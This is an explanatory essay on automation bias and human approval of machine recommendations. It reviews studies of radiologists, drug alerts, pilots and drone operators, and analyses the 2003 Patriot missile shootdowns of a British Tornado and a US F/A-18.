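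People miss very rare targets even more often. Mitroff and Biggs used data from a mobile game in which players screen luggage for illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

None of these people had much at stake. The best test with professionals is Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists at a large hospital, slowly enough that only about 1% of the cases the radiologists saw showed cancer. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in one sitting, so half the cases they saw showed cancer.

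The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in their normal clinical work and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six laboratory readers. The radiologists missed more in the clinic even though they believed real patients depended on them there, so training and high stakes evidently don't remove the effect.

Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the two settings differed in more than how rare cancer was. False positives fell from 27% in the laboratory to 20% in the clinic, a difference that was not statistically significant. The rates imply a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.4 in the clinic against 1.8 in the laboratory, so a change in threshold does not fully account for the results. With 50 cancers, the gap in sensitivity may be chance, but the radiologists may also have looked less closely when they expected to find nothing.

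Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, give a reason to suspect inattention. They had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of images, and found that people missed the rare ones mainly when their minds had wandered. A reviewer who has good reasons to raise their threshold for rejecting a request is still doing the job properly, unlike one who is daydreaming. The approval rate would rise the same way in both cases, and in practice the two probably occur together.

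### False alarms and hospital alerts

The rarity of wrong recommendations also limits how much software can help reviewers by flagging doubtful ones. Suppose 30 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and the software flags 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. It then flags 24 wrong recommendations and 97 right ones, so about four in five flags are false.

Designers of alarms usually accept false alarms and set the threshold very low, because they consider a missed emergency much worse. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes the resulting "crying wolf" effect, in which operators lose trust in the alarms and respond more slowly or not at all. This effect may also have influenced the app-store students.

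Evidence is mixed on whether false alarms make drivers ignore warnings. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites simulator studies in which drivers complied less with collision warnings that gave more false alarms, and others in which compliance stayed about the same. In its second experiment, drivers ignored the warning sounds whether or not they were fairly reliable. In one earlier study, false alarms helped because drivers who had learned to ignore the system were less affected when it failed to warn them.

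Hospitals provide the largest body of field data. When a doctor prescribes a drug, software may warn that the drug interacts with another one, that the patient is allergic to it or that the dose is too high. The doctor can change the order or override the alert. Experts have reviewed many of these overrides to judge whether they were right, and nobody has published a comparable review of target approvals. The override rates, like the click-through rates for browser warnings, don't carry over to weapons.

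Doctors override most alerts about drug interactions. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated an average override rate of 79.8%. An earlier analysis of 16 articles, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), put it at 90%. These rates alone don't show that doctors have stopped reading the alerts.

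Some of them probably have. But Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, collected 23 studies and found that the share of overrides that experts judged appropriate ran from 29.4% to 100%. The best illustration is a study of outpatient prescribing by Nanji and colleagues, which is in their review:

| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
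| --- | --- | --- |
| Drug allergy | 77.4% | 92% |
| Dose or drug unsuitable for the patient's kidneys | 78.0% | 12% |

Doctors overrode the allergy and kidney alerts at almost the same rate, but they were nearly always right to dismiss the allergy alerts and nearly always wrong to dismiss the kidney alerts. A hospital manager who looked only at the override rates would have treated the two as the same problem.

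A likely reason for the difference is that many allergy alerts are false. A patient's record may list an allergy that the patient doesn't have, or the patient may have taken the drug before without trouble, which is one of the most common reasons doctors give for these overrides. Herley made the same point about certificate warnings, but for allergy alerts somebody checked. Even so, *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that false alerts can make overriding automatic, so that doctors also miss the true ones.

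Even doctors who override many alerts may be using judgment. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers 24,849 alerts about drug interactions in primary care, of which doctors and other prescribers accepted 40%. The researchers examined eight overrides by each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates and judged 68.2% of these 496 overrides appropriate. The rest put patients at risk of harm such as heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure, so although these prescribers weren't ignoring every alert, they weren't checking well enough.

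The expert judgments also have weaknesses. Raters within a study agreed closely, but each study used its own criteria, and the share judged appropriate for drug interactions ranges from 0% to 95%. The raters mostly assessed whether the doctor's stated reason was acceptable under the guidelines. The most common reason is "will monitor", which a doctor can select without intending to monitor. Only five of the 44 studies in O'Sullivan and colleagues' review looked at what happened to patients.

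An alert can also be useful even when someone overrides it. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* points out that a doctor may override an alert and then order a heart test because of it, yet the log would count the alert as ignored. Similarly, an operator might approve a strike but delay it to get a better look, and the approval rate would not show the delay.

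### How much time and how many errors a real check needs

The time available for each decision can show that recommendations aren't being checked properly, even when the approval rate can't. If a machine produces 60 recommendations an hour and a proper check takes three minutes, checking them all would take three reviewers working without a pause. In practice it would take at least four, because recommendations arrive unevenly and three fully occupied reviewers would fall behind. If the log shows that one person decided all 60, that person had an average of at most one minute for each and can't have checked them all properly, whether the approval rate was 95% or 60%.

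Long review times don't show that operators are checking effectively, even though very short ones can suggest that they aren't. An operator who spends three minutes on every recommendation may be distracted, or may be relying on the same wrong label that caused the machine's error.

Finding out whether the checks work requires measuring the detection rate, which takes more errors than one might expect. In the example, the careful reviewer caught 24 of 30 errors, or 80%. With 30 cases, the standard error is the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 30, or about 7 percentage points. The usual 95% margin is roughly twice that, so the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 66% to 94%.

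Thirty errors are plenty to distinguish this reviewer from the careless one, who would catch one or two. But they are too few to tell whether a new screen layout has raised the detection rate from 75% to 85%, or whether a crew's rate has fallen ten points since last year. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many errors, which here means reviewing 4,000 recommendations.

Measuring how often operators catch the machine's errors gets harder as the machine gets more accurate. If one recommendation in 1,000 is wrong, collecting 30 errors takes about 30,000 recommendations, or 500 hours at 60 an hour. Someone also has to establish afterwards which recommendations were wrong, and after a strike the evidence may be destroyed or behind enemy lines. Evans and colleagues avoided both problems because they already knew which of their 100 mammograms showed cancer. Planted errors, which are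 recommendations known to be wrong and inserted as a test, would avoid the same problems in testing weapon operators.

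## Do operators catch wrong recommendations when their consent is required?

In the late 1990s Wesley Olson, a US Air Force officer, and the researcher Nadine Sarter planted errors in a flight simulator to see whether pilots would catch them. They were studying data link, which sends air traffic control instructions, called clearances, to the cockpit as text instead of by voice. A clearance can load directly into the aircraft's computers, but the pilot has to consent to it. This arrangement, called management by consent, is also used in weapon systems that require an operator's approval.

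Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, had 30 Boeing 757 pilots each fly eight descents while answering a series of clearances. Each descent contained a different planted conflict that the pilot should have refused or corrected. Pilots often missed the conflict and let the machine go ahead, especially when short of time.

The conflicts were of two kinds, which *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) had already described. In a goal conflict, the clearance itself is wrong. It may break another restriction on the flight or be impossible, like an order to "descend" to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the clearance is fine, but the computer does less or more than the pilot expects, or carries it out in an unexpected way.

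Pilots were particularly bad at noticing implementation conflicts, and they missed these most often when the computer did more than they expected. Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, gives an example. When a controller moves an aircraft to a parallel runway and the pilot enters the new runway into the flight computer, the computer also deletes the altitude limits stored for the approach. It does this because a change of runway often means landing from the opposite direction, which would make the old limits useless. Here, the controller still expects the aircraft to obey them.

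Pilots of highly automated aircraft have largely stopped scanning all of their instruments, according to Olson, and instead look at the particular indications that would confirm what they expect. For example, a pilot who wanted a new runway checks that the new runway is there. This check works when the computer does too little, because the expected change is missing, but not when it does too much, because the expected change is present and the extra action is somewhere the pilot has no reason to look.

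Suppose an operator types "engage the two launchers on the north road" and gets a plan that strikes both launchers but takes one of the drones away from guarding a convoy. The operator checks that the plan has two targets, on the right road, with a weapon for each, and all of that is correct. But the convoy loses its cover because the software made a change that the operator hadn't requested and so didn't think to check for.

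Nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the flight computer page with the necessary information still missed the error. Olson blames the page's clutter and its many similar-looking numbers.

Loading the clearances automatically also left pilots less aware of the current state of their own aircraft and less likely to notice a "descent" that was really a climb. When the aircraft then began to climb, some reacted late or tried to fix an autopilot they thought had failed. Entering the new altitude by hand at least makes a pilot handle the number. Accepting it with one action skips that step, as does answering a prompt that asks only for a "yes".

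Each of the eight descents had a conflict, far more than pilots meet in normal flying. The pilots therefore had more reason than usual to be suspicious, and the results are probably optimistic. But data link was new to them, and with practice they might have learned how it behaves.

### Following a machine against reliable instruments

Inattention could explain all of the pilots' failures. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on experiments at the University of Illinois at Chicago, describes a more direct test for automation bias, with 80 students in a simple flight simulation.

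The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a point on a map or one of four gauges went into a red zone. The eight flights, of about eight minutes each, included 100 such events. Half of the students had a monitoring aid that announced each event and told them what to do. The experimenters told this group that the aid sometimes made mistakes and that the gauges and the map were always right.

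The aid failed on 12 of the 100 events. On six of these it gave no instruction, and students using it missed an average of 2.44, or 41%. Students with no aid missed an average of 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. On the other six, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions, or 65%. Only one student followed none of them, and almost a quarter followed all six.

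The students followed the aid's wrong instructions even though they estimated that it was right only about 82% of the time, when it was actually right 94% of the time.

Students with the aid nevertheless did better overall, handling 88.7 of the 100 events correctly against 83.7 for those without it. They got about 11 more events right among the 88 on which the aid worked and about 6 fewer among the 12 on which it failed. At those rates, the aid would have stopped helping if it had failed on about one event in five. The students would also have been better off without it if each error on a failure event had counted twice as much as an ordinary error. In a weapon system, errors made by following a wrong instruction include strikes on the wrong target, so the outcome can be worse even when the total score is better.

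The experiment is unusually clean because the students knew that the gauges were infallible, so anyone who saw a gauge contradict the aid had no good reason to side with the aid. But many students may not have looked, since checking a gauge took attention away from the joystick, and a student earning course credit could reasonably decide that an aid that was usually right was good enough. A person can follow wrong advice because they never looked at the evidence, gave it too little weight, or looked but failed to take it in. The 65% figure doesn't show how often each of these happened.

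Professional pilots can also fail to take in the evidence. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots of highly automated aircraft fly scenarios in which the automation gave them similar opportunities for error. When the pilots later described how they made their decisions, they were likely to "remember" expected signs that had not been present. An investigator who asks an operator whether they checked a target may therefore get a sincere, detailed answer that is wrong.

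The experimenters told some pilots that they would have to answer for their performance, and this made no significant difference. But pilots who said they personally felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern only afterwards, and careful pilots may both check more and feel more accountable.

Olson reports research by Mosier and Skitka in which a second crew member caught relatively few errors. He attributes this to both people having much the same understanding of the situation and of the automation. In Hawaii, by contrast, the other officers could have stopped the alert because they had heard the word "exercise".

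Checking is even harder when there is no gauge to look at. Olson describes a study by Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) of a computer that suggested flight routes. When the computer failed to consider where a storm was heading, pilots often followed its risky suggestion. To reject the route, pilots had to work out the storm's future position and compare it with the aircraft's, which was the calculation the computer was supposed to do for them.

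Mary Cummings, an engineer at MIT, found a similar trade-off in an experiment on redirecting Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. A ranked recommendation from the computer made people faster, but it misled them when it was wrong. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) cites this work as evidence that people are likely to approve a computer's recommendations even when the system is unreliable.

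### Advice that changes a person's own answer

Some experiments measure the damage more directly by comparing people's judgments with and without the machine's answer. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

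| Radiologists | Rated correctly, usually | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The readers were trained professionals doing their everyday work, yet even the most experienced were wrong more often than right when the system made a wrong suggestion. Readers otherwise got about four in five cases right, so the errors were not simply due to an inability to read the images. Experience roughly doubled the share of wrong suggestions that readers resisted. However, the system erred on 12 of 40 cases, which is much worse than one a hospital would buy, and readers who had time to learn this might have stopped following its suggestions.

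Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, ran two experiments on simulated decisions to use lethal force. Participants judged from uncertain visual evidence whether the people in view were enemy combatants or civilians. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to kill. When the robot disagreed, participants usually reversed their decision, which made them considerably less accurate than they had been on their own. A physical robot in the room had no more influence than one on a screen. In the second experiment, the most humanlike robot had modestly more influence than the least humanlike one.

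A participant could change their mind without being biased. Suppose they are right seven times in ten and believe that the robot is right nine times in ten. If the robot's errors are independent of theirs and the two disagree, they should put the probability that the robot is right at (0.9 × 0.3) ÷ (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7), or about 79%, and switch. Their mistake was believing that the robot was so accurate, when it answered at random and gave them no reason to think so. Skitka's students had an instrument that they knew to be right, but these participants had little to weigh against the robot's answer except their own uncertain impression.

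The results are therefore more relevant to some weapon decisions than to others. For an operator who can see from a clear video that a vehicle is an ambulance, the video is close to Skitka's gauge. An operator with a blurred image from high altitude is in the position of Holbrook's participants, and will probably defer to a label for reasons that seem sensible at the time.

Time pressure makes people rely more on the machine. Olson summarises a review by Edland and Svenson (1993), which found that people in a hurry use less of the available information, give more weight to the sources they consider most important and stick to one strategy. An operator who considers the machine's label the most important source will use little else when hurried.

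*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025) gives a more mixed result. People made an initial judgment about faces, then revised it after seeing a simulated facial recognition system's answer. They relied on the system more when they had less time. When the system was wrong, their accuracy after seeing its answer was 31.1% lower than their initial accuracy at the slowest pace, 45.3% lower at the medium pace and 44.4% lower at the fastest.

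The researchers had predicted that people in a hurry would accept more of the system's errors, but the differences between the paces were not statistically significant. With only two system errors at each pace, the test was weak. The drop at the slowest pace is more useful for weapons, because it suggests that giving operators more time would still leave many errors uncorrected.

### Consent and veto with several drones

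Militaries want one person to control several drones, but requiring consent for every weapon release creates a bottleneck. An operator with four drones would have to answer four streams of requests. Management by exception removes the bottleneck by letting the system act unless the operator vetoes it.

Ruff and colleagues (2002 and 2004, summarised by Cummings and colleagues) found that operators controlling up to four drones did better when the system needed their consent to act than when it acted unless they vetoed it. Operators who had to approve each action had the best performance scores, understood the situation best and trusted the system most. Trust fell as the system became less reliable and the number of drones rose, and it was higher when operators took an active part in planning and carrying out decisions.

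Cummings and colleagues nevertheless warn that requiring consent can overwhelm an operator, and that performance can then fall dramatically as the workload grows. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) describes one experiment of this kind. Twelve people, nine of them officer cadets or serving Air Force officers, each controlled four simulated drones that had to destroy 19 targets in half an hour. Each person did this twice, once with 7 changes to the plan and once with 13.

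The researchers assigned three people to each of four levels of automation. Operators at the lowest level had only tables. The next level added a visual timeline, and the third added warnings of busy periods and recommendations for relieving them. At the highest level the machine armed and fired the weapons by itself, but a coloured box with a countdown appeared up to 30 seconds beforehand so the operator could veto the action.

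In the busier session, operators with a veto scored significantly higher than those with recommendations. In the quieter session, scores did not differ significantly between any of the levels of automation. Mitchell and colleagues had expected intermediate automation to do best, as it had in work by Ruff and colleagues.

This is weak evidence against requiring consent. None of the four levels of automation was management by consent, because the researchers left out level 5 of Sheridan's scale as too similar to levels 4 and 6. Operators who received recommendations still had to arm and fire every weapon themselves. They did badly mostly because the timeline highlighted problems far in the future. They kept asking headquarters to move deadlines, often until the last possible moment, and neglected the drones that needed immediate attention. A better timeline might have prevented this.

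Operators also gained points for destroyed targets. If an operator with a veto was distracted when the firing time arrived, the weapon fired and the operator usually gained points. A distracted operator at any other level missed the target. Operators with a veto could therefore gain points without making any decision, so a high score is weak evidence of whether they would have stopped a wrong attack.

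The experiment tested this separately by sending operators messages, with an audio alert, that a target was no longer to be attacked. Each operator nominally received two of these messages in the quieter session and three in the busier one. In total, operators destroyed one withdrawn target in the quieter session (about 4% of opportunities) and seven in the busier one (about 19%). The increase with workload was statistically significant.

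According to the report's summary, operators at the veto level made more of these errors. The full results are less clear. Operators with the least automation also made more of them than those in the middle, and a test across all four levels found no significant difference (p = 0.878). With three people at each level and eight errors in total, the experiment could have detected only a very large difference. It supports the claim that busy operators strike more wrong targets, but it doesn't show which arrangement would reduce such strikes.

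An expert observer rated operators with a veto as understanding the current situation better than the others. But they answered their commanders' questions as slowly as the operators who did everything by hand. Mitchell and colleagues think the operators with a veto had to work hard to follow what the machine was doing because they were not doing it themselves.

*Teammates Instead of Tools* compared four levels of autonomy in a drone target-identification task. People performed better and reported less stress and a lower workload when the drone acted with their consent, or acted unless they vetoed it, than at the two lower levels. Stress was slightly higher with the veto than with consent. One participant disliked "not having any control and just reviewing", and another wanted to confirm before the drone acted. At one of the lower levels the drone only gave advice, and people complained that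 they still had to study every picture.

That complaint matters because the purpose of an approval step is to have someone study every picture. Advice didn't reduce the workload because people still did the checking. Consent may have reduced it partly because they checked less, and the better scores don't rule this out.

Approving a proposal can also be easier than refusing one. Olson notes that in the survey in which airline pilots preferred consent, more than three quarters of the reported problems with overriding automation came from difficulty reprogramming it. Few came from difficulty taking manual control. An operator who rejects a plan for four drones must usually supply another, and under time pressure the extra work is a reason to approve the first one.

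### One approval or hundreds

Dunlap and colleagues (2006) tested a system in which armed drones proposed targets and routes, and an operator could accept, reject or replace each proposal. Operators controlled four, six or eight drones in increasingly complex surroundings. Cummings and colleagues quote the researchers' conclusion that operators "had become attenuated to automatically accepting the usually correct proposals". Operators killed more non-targets at higher levels of automation, and the final design limited each operator to four drones.

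This experiment is the closest to rubber-stamp approval in a weapon system. But the reported figure compares levels of automation. Showing that operators became less careful as the proposals went by would require comparing their early decisions with their later ones. The researchers' account is plausible, but the operators may have been just as ready to accept the first proposal as the hundredth.

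Most of the experiments in this field ask for repeated decisions, but they involve far fewer than a working operator would make.

| Experiment | Decisions per person | Errors planted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Olson and Sarter | A series of clearances over eight descents | One per descent, each different |
| Skitka | 100 events in just over an hour | 6 missing prompts and 6 wrong ones |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 50 mammograms | 12, all after the first ten |
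| Mitchell and colleagues | 38 targets in two half-hour sessions | About 5 withdrawn targets |

The flight-planning study is the main exception, because pilots chose a single route for a given situation. They can't have become used to clicking "yes" in that task, yet they followed the bad suggestions. The pilots in the data link study also met each particular conflict only once. So automation bias doesn't depend on long repetition, and preventing habituation to confirmation prompts wouldn't eliminate it.

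There is no comparable experiment on how these figures change after months of approvals. The students with the app store became much worse at refusing dangerous apps within three weeks, and nothing about automation bias suggests that it would protect an operator from the same decline. An operator could have both problems, trusting the machine too much at first and then gradually ceasing to read what it proposes.

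Wrong recommendations were also much more common in these experiments than they would be in a good weapon system. They made up 12% of the events in Skitka's study and 24% of all the mammograms. People miss more targets when targets are rare, as the baggage screeners' task showed, so operators may miss an even larger share of errors that occur once in a thousand cases. By contrast, people should learn to distrust a machine that is often wrong, and Skitka's students had an hour to do so.

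The participants' instructions also affect the result. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review of experiments on how much a machine reveals about its reasoning, found six in which people responded to a machine's proposals. In one, participants had to check proposals for unmanned vehicles against a set of criteria and choose the best. A person whose only task is to compare two plans against a list will probably do it carefully, but an operator who must also watch the vehicles and answer the radio has much less reason and time to do so.

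### Distrust, knowledge and experience

Some people reject good advice because it comes from a machine, a tendency researchers call algorithm aversion. It matters as much as automation bias when judging an approval step, because operators who refuse correct engagements at random would slow a unit down without making it safer.

*Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment* (2026) gave 57 master's students in computer science an average of eight recommendations each, taken from reports by the Dutch National Cyber Security Center. Some supposedly came from an AI and others from a human. The students tended to disagree with the ones attributed to AI, although they didn't consider the AI more biased than the human. Students who knew more about security were more likely to agree with the recommendations, but knowing more about machine learning made no difference.

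Future officers can be just as sceptical. *Robots in the moral loop* (2025) followed 62 US military cadets as they considered ethical dilemmas over three months with advice from either a robot or a human. Many of the cadets advised by the robot doubted that a computer could understand right and wrong, and some distrusted it even when they agreed with its conclusion. None mentioned following it blindly, and they justified any agreement with their own reasons, such as that fewer people would die.

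However, people seldom describe themselves as following anything blindly, and Skitka's students followed wrong instructions from an aid whose reliability they underrated. A cadet may well write that they don't trust the robot and still press the button it suggests. The study's evidence covers what cadets thought of the advice, so it doesn't show how they would act in a targeting cell with a queue of proposals.

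The cadets' distrust also concerned moral advice in particular. One called the robot "useful for intel" but did "not particularly trust it for advice". A targeting system mostly supplies what this cadet would call intel. For example, it labels a vehicle as a launcher, and the operator combines that label with the rules on whom to attack. An officer who would never let a machine decide whether a strike was justified might accept its label without question, even though the label can settle the moral decision.

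*Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (2026) used both human and machine advisers to test whether people give machines special treatment. Without that comparison, some of what looks like automation bias could be an ordinary tendency to go along with advice. The harm would be the same whichever tendency led an operator to approve a wrong strike. But if people defer to advice in general, replacing the machine's recommendation with a colleague's would not make an operator check it any more carefully.

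How much people trust AI advice appears to depend on how much they know about AI. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task with advice from a human or an AI. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. The participants were members of the public who faced no consequences for mistakes, so the pattern may be different for trained crews.

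Olson found a similar dip among pilots. Those with 600 to 1,500 hours in the Boeing 757 were the least likely to notice that the data link system was doing something wrong. He suggests that they had forgotten much of their initial training and didn't yet have enough experience to predict what the automation would do. The study had only 30 pilots to divide into groups, so this could be chance, but it fits his explanation of why pilots missed unexpected extra actions, since people need accurate expectations to notice departures from them.

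Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, found that pilots with low trust in the cockpit automation did worse at detecting conflicts, as did those with high trust in air traffic control. The second result makes sense, because a pilot who assumes that the controller is right won't question the clearance. The first is the reverse of what a simple account of automation bias would predict, which is that people who trust the machine most miss the most errors. Low trust in the automation may be a sign that a pilot finds it confusing, and a confused pilot is wary of everything it does but can't tell which of its actions is wrong. If so, telling operators to be more sceptical would make them refuse more proposals without helping them choose which ones to refuse.

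## What happened in the Patriot shootdowns of 2003?

During the invasion of Iraq in spring 2003, US Army Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three airmen aboard. Unlike the people in the simulator experiments, the Patriot crews were at war and believed that missiles were coming at them or at the troops they were protecting. Several later inquiries disagree on whether anybody approved each launch.

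### How a Patriot battery fires

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control van where two soldiers watch screens. Its computer sorts the objects the radar tracks into aircraft, ballistic missiles and other missiles. Each battery reports to a battalion command centre, where staff can see the tracks from several batteries.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the Patriot system's two modes. In semi-automatic mode (management by consent), the system fires only if an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode (management by exception), it fires unless an operator halts the engagement. An operator can also abort a missile in flight.

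John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, began working on the Patriot in the late 1970s. One of the contractor's engineers told him that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an early-1970s system designed to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and a computer is more likely to mistake one thing for another. The Army first fielded the Patriot in 1984 with guidance that units should not use automatic mode.

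In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles because ballistic missile engagements are too fast and complex for people to carry out each step. The Army came out of the war very confident in the mode. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning against relying on it, but the warning had no effect. His main objection was that the mode was nearly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator could influence an engagement.

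According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, the Patriot batteries' job in 2003 was to shoot down ballistic missiles. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal, but they had no role against aircraft. Neither crew, then, ever decided to shoot at an aircraft. The rules protected friendly pilots only as long as the computer classified their planes correctly.

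### The Tornado

The Tornado, ZG710, was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait at 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March. It had just begun its descent, at a little under 18,000 feet, when the Patriot missile hit it. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises what the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry found.

The Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its screen showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The battery sent an identification friend-or-foe (IFF) query, a coded signal that a friendly aircraft's equipment answers automatically. It received no reply, and the crew launched, in compliance with the rules of engagement for self-defence.

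The computer identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other features, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and a Tornado starting its descent met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have.

The IFF query therefore gave the crew very little protection. The computer had already counted the missing reply among its reasons for classifying the track as a missile, so the missing reply couldn't serve as an independent check on that classification. Both a missile and a friendly aircraft with broken IFF equipment would fail to reply.

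The board concluded that the Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit might not show. The navigator had checked the switches, and they were in the right position. The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used over Iraq. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and it could reach its battalion only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought a crew with a wider picture of the airspace would have been more likely to recognise the track as friendly.

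The crew had about one minute to decide. The Army trained Patriot crews "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", as the board put it. This crew's training had concentrated on generic threats and hadn't prepared them to identify false alarms. If they had delayed firing, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft.

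So a crew no more skilled or suspicious than this one might have spared the Tornado just by acting more slowly. But if the missile had been real, the same delay could have let it destroy the radar and possibly kill the crew.

Investigators for US Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the failure of the Tornado's IFF. They found that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and without negligence, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board, by contrast, listed the IFF fault as one of eight contributory factors, five of which concerned how the Army had programmed, trained, equipped or instructed its Patriot units.

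### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, some commanders wanted a second look before any launch. According to Hawley, units stayed in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone brought a launcher to ready.

On 2 April two F/A-18s were near Karbala, in central Iraq, returning to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*. According to Central Command's summary, reported in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one Patriot battery mistook an F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and notified the battalion command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also reported a missile and concluded that it was itself the target. Each report made the operators at the other sites more confident.

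According to Hawley, the tactical director at the command centre then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare for an engagement. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure.

According to Hawley, the missile track was false and came from electromagnetic interference between radars. The interceptor uses its own seeker as it nears the target. The seeker found no ballistic missile but detected the F/A-18. The interceptor steered into the jet and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, who was 30.

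This differs from Central Command's version, in which the operators misread the flight path of the jet itself. The difference affects what a careful operator could have found out, because an aircraft's own track should show an aircraft's speed, while a phantom track might show a missile's.

In both accounts, the second look failed because the commanders had tied it to the wrong step. Bringing a launcher to ready sounds like preparation, and in semi-automatic mode it would have been, but in automatic mode, with a supposed missile on the screen, it removed the last barrier to firing. The pilots in Olson and Sarter's simulator also had trouble when the computer did more than they expected.

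The Army's board of inquiry recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missiles in flight, which Hawley considered an obvious case of hindsight bias. White's father said that the missiles destroyed the plane less than ten seconds after White saw them launch, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. The Washington Post reported that Central Command eventually decided no disciplinary action was warranted.

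### Who approved the launches?

In the British account, a person decided to fire at the Tornado, and the crew had about a minute to choose. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, instead describes a management-by-exception system that gave operators ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. Cummings takes this from a report by the 32nd Army Air and Missile Defense Command, the Patriots' headquarters in the war, and applies it to both shootdowns.

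Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's attempts to fit the system to its operators, also gives the decision time for the Tornado as less than ten seconds. In the 2017 paper he attributes both shootdowns to the Army's reliance on automatic mode, but the F/A-18 is the only case in which he explicitly states that the system was in that mode. Bertuccelli (2004), in *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, a set of student slides from MIT, reports only that people "believed" at the time that the system was in automatic mode during the shootdowns.

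The sources also conflict on the F/A-18 shootdown. The Washington Post reported that the command centre had ordered the launch of two missiles. In the passage of the investigation quoted by NBC News, the centre "ordered the targeted battery to launch status", after which two missiles launched. The quoted wording fits Hawley's account. The investigators added that somebody had violated the procedures for obtaining launch status, but their public summary did not explain how.

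| Source | Tornado | F/A-18 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UK Ministry of Defence | The crew launched and had about a minute to decide | Not covered |
| Central Command, as the press reported it | The crew fired in perceived self-defence | The command centre ordered a launch (The Washington Post) or ordered "launch status" (NBC News) |
| Hawley | Less than ten seconds to decide, apparently in automatic mode | Automatic mode, in which an order to get ready set off the launch |
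| Cummings | Ten seconds to veto | Ten seconds to veto |

Two guesses could reconcile the accounts of the Tornado shootdown, though none of the sources supports either. The minute may be measured from when the track first appeared, and the ten seconds from when the computer decided to engage. "The crew launched" may be loose wording for a crew that let an automatic launch go ahead.

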